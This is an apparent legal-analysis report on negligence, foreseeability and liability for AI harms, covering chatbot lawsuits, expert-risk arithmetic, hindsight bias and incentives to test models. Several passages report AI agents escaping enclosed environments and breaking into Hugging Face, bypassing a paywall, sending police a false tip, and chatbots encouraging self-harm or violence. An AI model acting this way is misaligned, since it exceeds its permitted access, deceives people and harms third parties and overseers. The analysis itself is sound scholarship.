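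The estimate of three cases a year was far too low. Eckert (1992), in *The AIDS Blood-Transfusion Cases*, reported that over 4,000 people had contracted AIDS through transfusions by the end of 1991, which would have taken more than 1,300 years at that rate. But retrospective figures vary. *An Economic Analysis of Liability for Aids-contaminated Blood Products*, a law journal article, cites an estimate of only 600 infections from 60 million units of blood, or one in 100,000 units.

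### A $20 million safeguard

Suppose an AI developer could spend $20 million to isolate its agents from the internet more securely, and this would halve the chance that one of them escapes and causes $10 billion of damage. If P is the chance without the safeguard, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of P/2 × $10 billion, or P × $5 billion. That is more than $20 million whenever P is above 0.4%.

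| Expert | Estimate of P | Expected loss prevented | Was it careless to omit the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | $500,000 | No |
| B | 0.1% | $5 million | No |
| C | 1% | $50 million | Yes |
| D | 10% | $500 million | Yes |

A and B differ by a factor of ten, but the safeguard was not worth the money on either estimate, so the jury does not have to choose between them. It only has to decide whether the chance of harm was above or below 0.4%.

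The experts may also disagree about how well the precaution works. If the safeguard would reduce the chance of an escape by only a tenth, it is worth $20 million only when P is above 2%. C would then side with the developer even if her estimate of the risk stayed the same.

### Averaging the experts or choosing one

American law has no fixed rule for combining experts' estimates. One obvious method is to average them, but the result depends on the kind of average. The developer was careless if the risk is taken to be the ordinary mean of the four estimates (2.8%), but not if it is taken to be the geometric mean (0.32%), which forecasters often use when estimates differ by large multiples.

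The ordinary mean fits the Hand formula better because, if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is the average of the four expected losses. But D's estimate then makes up 90% of the total. Even a jury that gave D only a one-in-25 chance of being right would reach 0.4% from her estimate alone. This gives a claimant's lawyer an incentive to find the admissible expert with the highest estimate. Averaging also gives too much weight to experts who all rely on the same study.

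Jurors are more used to deciding which expert to believe. This lets them consider who had better data and who held up under cross-examination, but it can discard important information. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that A is right and a 40% chance that D is. If they adopt A's figure, the developer wins easily. If they weight the two estimates by those probabilities, they get a risk of about 4%, ten times the threshold.

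Choosing one side makes sense for questions about the past, such as whether a delay killed a patient, because the jury need only decide what is more likely than not. Breach is different, because the developer had to act before anyone knew which expert was right. A reasonable company with good grounds for taking both A and D seriously would not have acted as if D were certainly wrong. The jury should therefore ask what a careful company would have done given the disagreement. That company could still have given D's figure little weight if she had no method behind it.

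### Small risks that are cheap to remove

Two English-law cases offer a way to avoid choosing between the estimates when a precaution costs very little. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground near Manchester, and it struck Bessie Stone in the road about a hundred yards away. Balls had reached that road only about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords held that the club was not negligent, because a reasonable person could disregard so small a risk.

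Lord Reid, one of the judges, reached this result without comparing the risk with the price of a higher fence. He thought that if a club could not play at a ground without putting people in substantial danger, it should not play there at all. On that view, if D is right, the developer could not defend itself by pointing to the cost of the safeguard. English judges have weighed cost more openly since then.

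Reid returned to the subject in *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London. Engineers on a ship called the *Wagon Mound* had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. Welding on a nearby wharf set it alight, and the fire damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that a competent engineer would have considered a fire possible but very unlikely. The Privy Council held the ship's operator liable because stopping the leak would have cost nothing and saved oil. Reid explained that *Bolton* allows people to ignore a small risk only if they have a good reason, such as the expense of removing it.

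An earlier case about the same fire had the opposite result. In 1961 the Privy Council rejected a claim by the wharf's owner because the evidence was that nobody could have foreseen oil burning on water. The owner had little reason to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since its own men had gone on welding. A court's finding on foreseeability can therefore depend on what the parties choose to prove.

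Even on A's figure, halving the chance of an escape is worth $500,000, so a developer that could do it for $50,000 should. Cancelling an agent's passwords when its task ends might be such a precaution. The argument is weaker for safeguards that slow a system down or block legitimate users, because they make the system less useful even if they cost little to install.

### Public benefits and enormous losses

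The burden of a precaution includes other people's losses. Suppose the $20 million safeguard also delays a useful agent, and the delay costs hospitals and other customers $100 million. The burden is then $120 million, and the safeguard is worthwhile only if P is above 2.4%. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the way negligence accounts for benefits a reason to make it the main basis of liability for advanced AI, because much of the benefit of these systems goes to people who never pay the developer.

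Benefits are as hard to estimate as risks, and the developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. Customers who wait a month for a product also lose only a month's use of it, or less if a competitor sells something similar.

When losses are very large, the formula has the opposite problem and can require too much care. The jury counts the whole $10 billion even if the company could never pay it. If the feared loss is human extinction, eight billion lives at $5 million each come to $40 quadrillion, so a $20 million safeguard would be justified if it cut the chance of extinction by one in two billion. Almost any precaution would then be compulsory, including some that conflict with each other. The calculation could also justify releasing a risky model if it had a tiny chance of preventing some other catastrophe.

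No one could sue after human extinction, but a court could face the problem after a smaller accident. Breach takes into account all the foreseeable harms that a precaution would have reduced. If an escaped AI agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim could therefore argue that better isolation would also have made a catastrophe less likely. A judge would probably keep that argument from the jury as too speculative, and would be right to if the victim's own type of loss is enough to justify the precaution.

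### Judging the risk after the accident

Few jurors do this arithmetic. Standard instructions usually leave out the formula and ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Lay people may also understand "reasonable" differently from judges. In Kneer's experiments, mock jurors judged whether conduct was reasonable partly by how it turned out, even when the person could not have controlled the outcome. He concluded that this is part of what they mean by the word, not a mistake in applying it.

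Jurors who get the formula can still misjudge the risk, because they know the accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995) tested this on 76 Stanford students with a half-hour recording and slides about a city's new drawbridge. An operator on duty all winter would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost $1 million. The students were told that the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

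The evidence on that chance was mixed. The river had risen dangerously in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years. One group of students heard this evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% chose to hire the operator. A second group heard it at a trial after a flood, and 57.7% held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. In that group 56% held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference.

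The experiment has weaknesses. Each student decided alone, and nobody told those at the trial that the claimant had the burden of proof. A trial may also make people want to find someone to blame. The students who heard the evidence before the flood may have been too relaxed about the risk. But the gap is large, and it appeared even though the students had an exact threshold to apply.

Later research mostly supports the finding. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. Some participants read that a flood then killed three people, and others read that the river stayed low. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. When other participants saw both endings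 side by side, about 80% gave nearly the same probability of a flood in each case, which suggests that people regard the difference as an error.

Some evidence goes against hindsight bias in general. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment that made the bias famous, two of which failed. Leaving the decision to judges may not help where the bias does occur. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment on a criminal case, in which judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

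When experts disagree widely, it is also partly rational for jurors to judge the risk as higher in hindsight. Suppose the jury at first thinks A, B, C and D equally likely to be right, and then learns that an agent did escape and cause the damage. By Bayes' rule, the chance that D was right rises from 25% to 90%, because the disaster was far more likely if her estimate was correct. The disaster is real evidence about the danger but not about what the developer could have known beforehand, and the law requires jurors to keep the two separate.

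An earlier warning might help them to do so. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, warned half of 132 participants about hindsight before they read anything about the case, whereas Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave his warning only after describing the flood. The participants Conklin warned put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, against 56% among the others. But he had no group that judged the risk without knowing the outcome, so his result does not show whether the warning brought the estimates down to the right level or below it. Courts could also try negligence first and conceal the injury until later, but jurors would guess that something had gone wrong because there was a trial. Expert evidence on the bias is not a dependable remedy either, since courts seem reluctant to admit it merely to warn jurors, according to Temple Law School's *I’m Not an Eye Doctor, But I’m Here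 to Help You*.

Of the remedies Kneer and Skoczeń tried, giving participants an expert's probability estimate worked best. When participants read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on their judgments of negligence, although it still affected how much they blamed the farmer. Even so, over half of them estimated the chance at more than 5%. They also had only one expert's estimate to consider. If A had testified to 0.01% and D to 10%, jurors who knew about the disaster would have had a defensible reason to believe D.

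A developer might do better with an estimate that it wrote down before release, along with its reasons, because that would give the jury a figure free of hindsight. But if the figure was 1% and the company had decided against the $20 million safeguard, the claimant would use the estimate as evidence against the company.

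## How is foreseeability being argued in lawsuits over AI?

Most lawsuits over injuries from AI so far concern chatbots, and judges have mainly ruled on whether a claim may go ahead. For that ruling, the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so a claimant can win it without proving anything and before any expert has testified.

### *Garcia* and the duty to chatbot users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that it owed Setzer no duty of care because it did not have the kind of special relationship with him that a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of him.

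In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty on another basis. She relied on *McCain v. Florida Power*, a 1992 case about a man whose trenching machine hit an underground electric cable. In that case, the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty to take precautions. A later Florida court added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway noted that the complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. She held that they had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing it.

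*McCain* helps claimants at the duty stage because it leaves the details of the injury to proximate cause. Conway had to decide only whether the app posed a general threat, not whether anyone could have predicted the boy's death. Garcia might have found it harder to establish a duty in a state where judges examine the particular injury at the duty stage.

Conway also let a product liability claim proceed against Google as a component supplier. According to the legal blog AI Laws, Garcia had alleged that Google's language model was central to making the chatbots seem human.

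Conway was not prepared to hold, so early in the case, that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. If a higher court held that it is, some claims might fail even if the injury was foreseeable. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true.

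### Court orders in 2026

Two orders against OpenAI decided even less about negligence. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, whom Soelberg killed before killing himself. The suit blames ChatGPT for feeding Soelberg's delusions. Seeborg reasoned that similar proceedings in the state courts would not resolve every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law on overlapping lawsuits, Courthouse News reports. He did not decide whether anyone could have foreseen the deaths.

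A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the doctrine that makes people liable for such things as lending a car to a drunk driver. She argues that OpenAI owed "foreseeable victims" reasonable care in deciding whose access to restore, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. A state judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a temporary measure to protect her and did not find OpenAI negligent.

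If Doe's allegations are true, she has a strong argument on foreseeability. She says that OpenAI cut off the man's access, confirmed the decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologised to him. She then reported him as her stalker. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. A jury would not need an expert on AI risk to understand such a report. She may have more trouble proving causation, because the man might have harassed her without a chatbot. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, told the Daily Journal that the causation was "very attenuated".

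Many of the Californian suits are now before a single court in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). In July the claimants' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

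Uncertainty about what an AI system can do may help claimants at this early stage. In July 2026, a Delaware judge ruled on the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google had deliberately built bias against him into its AI model. He said he had learned this from the chatbot. According to Claims Journal (2026), the judge thought it was too early to discount the possibility when nobody had established exactly what the AI could do. Starbuck was not suing for negligence, but a developer that asks a judge to dismiss a negligence claim because its model is unpredictable could get a similar answer.

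### What did OpenAI know about the user?

OpenAI mostly disputes causation in its defence to the claim by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025. The company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, adds that OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT.

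The 100 messages are evidence that OpenAI took a precaution. They also suggest that its system repeatedly detected signs of danger, which would make it hard to argue that harm to this user was unforeseeable. The family could reply that after ten or fifty such messages, a reasonable company would have done something else, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent.

The parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, are suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says he was healthy and had no history of mental illness. If so, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that he would have come to harm anyway, but his parents would find it harder to argue that the company should have noticed he was at risk. Their case therefore depends more on whether OpenAI should have foreseen a danger to teenagers in general. The father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google in federal court in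 California in March 2026. He alleges that its Gemini chatbot drew his son into worsening delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, as O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reported. Jonathan later killed himself. His father argues that Google's negligent design foreseeably caused the death, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

Some claims would involve little dispute about the hazard. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for cutting down the medicine that prevented her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Doctors have long known that stopping such medicine can be fatal. The parties are more likely to argue about what safeguards OpenAI should have had and whether the advice caused her death.

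OpenAI's foreseeability argument is strongest when a user attacks someone else. A woman suing over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

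The parties would again describe the same event at different levels of generality. OpenAI describes the risk as one man's plans. The claimant can describe it as the risk that a chatbot will encourage somebody to commit violence, and under *McCain* a judge might accept the broader description. But Florida courts do not usually hold a defendant liable for a stranger's crime unless it controlled the criminal, the place or the means. The claimant would have to persuade the judge that ChatGPT was part of the means, which would be easier if it helped to plan the attack than if the gunman only mentioned his anger. In another suit, over a murder in North Carolina, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT produced a "personalized plan" for a woman to kill her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

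British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province blames the company for not notifying the authorities. It says OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's chats as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If these allegations are true, OpenAI would struggle to plead ignorance, because its own employees had identified both the danger and a way to reduce it.

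A general policy of reporting users to the police would produce many false alarms. If developers reported even one in 100,000 of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week, the police would receive 7,000 reports a week. A court would have to weigh that burden and the loss of privacy against the lives such reports might save. It could give these concerns less weight in the Tumbler Ridge case if the staff had already singled out this user.

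Global News counted 37 claims against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (*Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers say the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

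Canadian judges can be strict about foreseeability. In a case the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018, a garage had left a car unlocked with its keys inside. Two teenagers stole it and crashed, and one suffered a severe brain injury. The court held that the garage owed him no duty, because the evidence showed that theft was foreseeable but not that it was foreseeable a thief would drive dangerously and hurt someone. A Canadian judge might therefore want evidence that OpenAI should have expected violence and not just misuse, which a warning from its own staff would provide.

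### The attorneys general

State governments are mainly bringing a different kind of case, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that ChatGPT has promoted violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

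A state can normally show that a company misled its customers without proving that the company could have foreseen a particular injury. But the states also rely on whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. If the courts make OpenAI disclose internal warnings, private claimants could use them as evidence of foreseeability. Iowa has added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

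### After the first agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in enclosed environments reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about the incident, according to Bernard and Hendrix. In a complaint filed on 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups allege that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI did not find out until days later.

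Reports about other agents followed. The groups cite the New York Times on an OpenAI agent's attempt to break into a university's digital library, and the BBC on access to an Australian government health site. They also cite ABC News on an Anthropic model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Reuters on a Claude model that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They say developers later investigated thousands of such events. The four examples vary considerably in seriousness, and none involved a physical injury.

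Before July, a developer could have argued that the evidence for such escapes came mostly from experiments and predictions. That argument is now much weaker, and not only for OpenAI. *Borel* holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert, and experts on AI agents would almost certainly have seen the news about Hugging Face. A judge deciding duty now has an example of a similar incident to consider, and a jury deciding breach can assign a higher probability to an escape.

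The July incident makes another computer break-in easy to foresee, but it does not make every later harm foreseeable. It is weaker evidence, for example, that an agent might send the police a false tip, which involves no break-in. After the Philadelphia report, a developer would have trouble calling a false tip unforeseeable too. A later incident cannot show what a developer should have known earlier, so Hugging Face could not use the September reports to prove what OpenAI should have foreseen in July.

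A similar rule applies to safeguards that a defendant improves after an accident. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally cannot use those improvements to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The rule covers only changes made after the claimant's injury. If OpenAI strengthened its enclosures in August, Hugging Face could not use the change to prove that OpenAI had been careless in July. But someone injured by another developer's agent in October could use it to show that stronger enclosures were feasible.

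Lawsuits can also give other companies notice, whether or not the allegations are true. Once Garcia sued, every chatbot company had reason to know that a mother was blaming a chatbot for her son's suicide.

The main obstacle for most victims of the reported agent incidents may be the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses, rather than foreseeability. That reluctance would affect a platform that had only spent money cleaning up after a break-in, but not a patient who was hurt because an agent had disabled a hospital's computers.

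### The complaint against five developers

The November complaint is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Besides the executives' predictions of catastrophe, the advocacy groups quote a document that Anthropic had filed two days earlier to sell shares to the public. In it, the company said that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so a jury might discount the statement. Still, a company that had warned investors of such a loss would find it awkward to tell a jury that no reasonable developer would have thought of it.

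The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, rather than for negligence. They want an injunction, not compensation. They do not have to prove that a developer owed them a duty of care, although private claimants under this statute must normally have lost money or property because of the practice. One test of unfairness weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, so a court applying it might hear much of the evidence that a jury would hear about breach in a negligence case.

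A negligence claimant could use the quotations but should be careful with the rest of the argument. The groups allege that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems. If so, better safeguards might not have prevented the claimant's injury, and the claimant would have to argue that the developer should not have run the system at all, which is a much more expensive precaution than a filter or a stronger enclosure.

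### Does unpredictability excuse the developer?

Legal scholars disagree about what should happen when an AI system injures somebody in a way its developer did not expect, and Abungu summarises several of their positions. Yavar Bathaee asks how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee a model's behaviour when the people who built it cannot. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can predict how an AI system will fail, nobody can know which tests or precautions would be enough. They also think a system's unforeseeable actions may break the causal link between a human mistake and the injury. These scholars see these problems as shortcomings of traditional tort law, but a defendant could use the same reasoning to argue it isn't liable.

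Maarten Herbosch thinks negligence law needs only modest changes. In his view, a court can hold a developer or user liable if a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause. He accepts that complex misalignment and criminal misuse make foreseeability uncertain, but he would hold a developer liable if it could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil's approach would not help a claimant if a judge had already ruled that the developer owed no duty of care.

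Abungu therefore concentrates on duty. He wants judges to accept that, in general, autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. His main reason is that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. He borrows an example from Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, in which an engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the water comes from. AI developers similarly specify a goal and leave the system to work out how to reach it. They could use more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees, but they prefer opaque ones that perform better. Abungu thinks it is unfair to let them use that opacity as an excuse.

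Abungu answers the objection that opacity is a property of such complex systems by arguing that developers could still draw the boundaries of their designs differently, and that failing to do so is a choice. He gives little weight to companies' spending on research into how their models work, because he thinks they treat it as secondary to performance. The fact that the whole industry uses the same methods doesn't help them either, since courts have often found customary practice careless.

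Abungu's argument is strongest where a more transparent system could do the job. A hospital could schedule operations with ordinary rule-based software, so a developer that sells it an unpredictable agent has taken an avoidable risk. But rule-based software can't do the work of a general-purpose agent, so for those systems the choice is whether to build them at all. The argument also shows only that the developer should have expected surprises, not that any particular injury was foreseeable. Expecting surprises is a good reason to take precautions, such as testing the agent more and limiting what it can do, so the argument is at least as useful for proving breach as for proving duty.

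The reform's effect would depend on the state. Arizona judges already leave foreseeability out when deciding duty, and Florida's *McCain* rule is close to what Abungu wants. His proposal would matter most where judges still ask whether the particular injury was foreseeable. It covers only personal injuries, so it would not help a company whose computers an AI agent had broken into. Because he would leave breach and proximate cause to a detailed examination of the facts, a developer could still win before a jury if the accident was bizarre.

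### A model misused to make a pathogen

A biological attack would be a harder test of these ideas. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer builds filters to block such requests but accidentally leaves them off one group of accounts. A man with one of those accounts uses the model to help him make a pathogen, then releases it. A woman who catches the disease sues the developer in California.

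The first issue is duty. In California, as in Florida, a defendant does not usually have to protect people from a criminal unless it had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or helped to create the danger. The woman would argue that the developer created the danger by giving the public a model that could help with such an attack. The judge could still use the *Rowland* factors to make an exception.

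The developer would probably cite *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which a worker caught COVID-19 on the job and infected his wife. The California Supreme Court held that his employer owed her no duty, even though her infection was foreseeable, because such a duty could expose employers to an enormous number of claims. A pathogen released on purpose could also infect an enormous number of people. But the employer in *Kuciemba* had not created the virus, and the duty would have burdened businesses throughout the state. A duty to apply filters that already exist would affect only a few AI developers. The woman suing the developer should therefore have a reasonable chance of establishing that it owed her a duty.

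To show breach, the plaintiff can point to a precaution that the developer had already built. If extending the filters to the remaining accounts would have cost $1 million and an outbreak would cause $10 billion of harm, the extension was worth making as long as it lowered the chance of an outbreak by more than one in 10,000. Some experts might estimate a smaller reduction, but the developer had already judged the precaution worth taking, as with the gap in Anthropic's filters.

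Expert disagreement would help the developer more on factual cause. The woman has to prove that the man would probably have failed without the model. The developer's expert could testify that the man still needed materials and practical skill, and that another company's unfiltered model would have given him the same instructions. The chat logs might show where he got stuck and whether the model's answers solved the problem.

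Last, the developer would argue that the man's crime broke the chain of proximate cause. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument in terrorism cases. Federal appeals courts rejected claims against the makers of fertiliser used to bomb the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, partly because the bombers' crimes were an independent cause of the deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, a federal judge in New York let claims against the airlines and Boeing go ahead. He thought a jury could find it foreseeable that hijackers who got into a cockpit would crash the plane.

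Under the usual American rule, a crime does not break the chain of causation if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The rule favours the woman, because the filters existed only to stop people like this man. A developer that had tested its model for this kind of misuse could hardly call the misuse an independent event that nobody expected. It would have a better argument if the man had asked innocent-looking questions about ordinary biology that no reasonable filter would have blocked.

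An English court might be harder to persuade. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped at night while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The supervisors knew that the boys might try to escape by boat. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, but Lord Reid said that a person's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely to happen". Few experts would say that a gap in an AI developer's filters was very likely to lead to a biological attack, even if they thought the risk serious enough to justify closing the gap.

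## Does liability for known risks discourage developers from looking for them?

The developer in the pathogen example weakened its own defence by testing its model, because the results showed that it knew of the danger. A rival that had never run the test would have had a stronger defence. In *Gilead*, the California Supreme Court feared that liability would discourage early drug research in a similar way. Ramakrishnan considers the problem a serious limit on what tort law can do about frontier AI.

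A company that investigates a danger may produce evidence that its product causes harm, which helps claimants win compensation, and evidence that its managers knew, which can also bring punitive damages. The company may therefore prefer not to look or, if it has already found something, not to look further or tell anyone. Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure has some of this effect even without lawsuits, since bad news puts customers off. But regulators can make car and chemical companies test their products, and he sees no comparable regime for AI. The companies that build the most capable models have most of the expertise needed to study them, so everyone else relies on those companies to find the dangers.

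He slightly overstates the lack of regulation, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release new frontier models.

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner wrote that requiring claimants to prove causation discourages manufacturers from testing their products. A manufacturer is usually in the best position to study whether its chemical causes cancer, but if it does no studies, a claimant may be unable to prove general causation, meaning that the chemical can cause the disease.

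Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can either keep a model on its own computers, where it can log what users do, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run it. If a criminal uses the published version in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model he used. The causation rule thus rewards the riskier kind of release, although a jury could find that choice careless.

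### What ignorance is worth

Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) models a company that first decides whether to pay for information about a danger and then decides how much care to take. In this model, strict liability gives the company the right incentive to investigate. Negligence does so only if the court also considers whether the company should have found out more.

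Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new scheduling agent has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed agent would cause $100 million of injuries. A $2 million test would reveal the flaw, and a $20 million repair would remove it. Repairing the agent without testing it is not worthwhile, because that would cost $20 million to prevent an expected loss of $10 million. The best plan is to test the agent and repair it only if it is flawed, at an expected cost of $2 million + 10% × $20 million = $4 million.

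| Liability rule | Company's expected cost without the test | With the test | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4 million | Tests |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | $0 | $4 million | Stays ignorant |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | $10 million | $4 million | Tests |

A company that did not run the test pays nothing under the middle rule, because the repair was not worth its cost given what the company knew, but it is liable under the last rule, because a reasonable company would have run the test.

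These figures assume that injured people always win when they are legally entitled to compensation. If they could prove their case only 30% of the time without a test, not testing would cost the company $3 million, less than the $4 million cost of testing. Testing is cheaper only if they win more than 40% of the time. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because claimants must still prove causation. Punitive damages equal to the compensation, as in *Johnson*, would lower the threshold to 20%.

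The temptation not to test is stronger when a problem is expensive to fix. If no repair existed and the company had to withdraw a flawed agent, giving up $60 million, testing would cost it $8 million on average. That is less than the $10 million in expected injuries, but the company would test only if claimants could win at least 80% of the time. This is closer to the position of a developer that suspects its model has hidden aims and doesn't know how to remove them.

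### Why a developer might look anyway

American courts normally ask what a company should have known. *Borel* requires manufacturers to test their products, and in *Johnson* Monsanto's reluctance to run tests its consultant had recommended became evidence against it. Not knowing about a risk helps a defendant most when nobody has suggested looking for it. AI developers can seldom make that argument, because outside researchers keep publishing lists of things that might go wrong.

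A record of testing can also help the defence. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which a developer had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, told the court in the Raine case that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

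The Raine family's complaint uses the same period against OpenAI. It alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google's rival model, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If OpenAI had done no testing, it would have lost a defence, but fewer employees might have objected to the schedule.

Expert disagreement weakens the incentive to test. A jury will readily find that a reasonable company would have tested for a danger that nearly all specialists expect. But if most specialists think the danger is imaginary, the company has a fair chance of persuading the jury that it had no reason to test. In the example, this lowers the probability that claimants win, perhaps below the 40% needed to make testing worthwhile. Developers therefore have the least legal incentive to investigate disputed risks, where new evidence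 would be most valuable.

### What the rules of evidence protect

Rule 407, a federal rule of evidence, stops claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, though they can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. The rule gives less protection to the research behind an improvement. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not cover tests that a manufacturer had run after a crash. Suppose an AI agent escapes, and the developer's engineers write a report on the cause and then build a stronger enclosure. Rule 407 would stop a claimant from using the new enclosure to prove negligence, but probably not from using the report.

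Companies can keep some internal communications and documents out of court by involving lawyers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so an engineer who tells a lawyer that a monitor failed can still be asked in court whether it failed. A separate rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Companies can't rely on either rule for ordinary safety work. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a large data breach, even though the report was commissioned through the bank's law firm, because the bank would have needed a similar report without any litigation.

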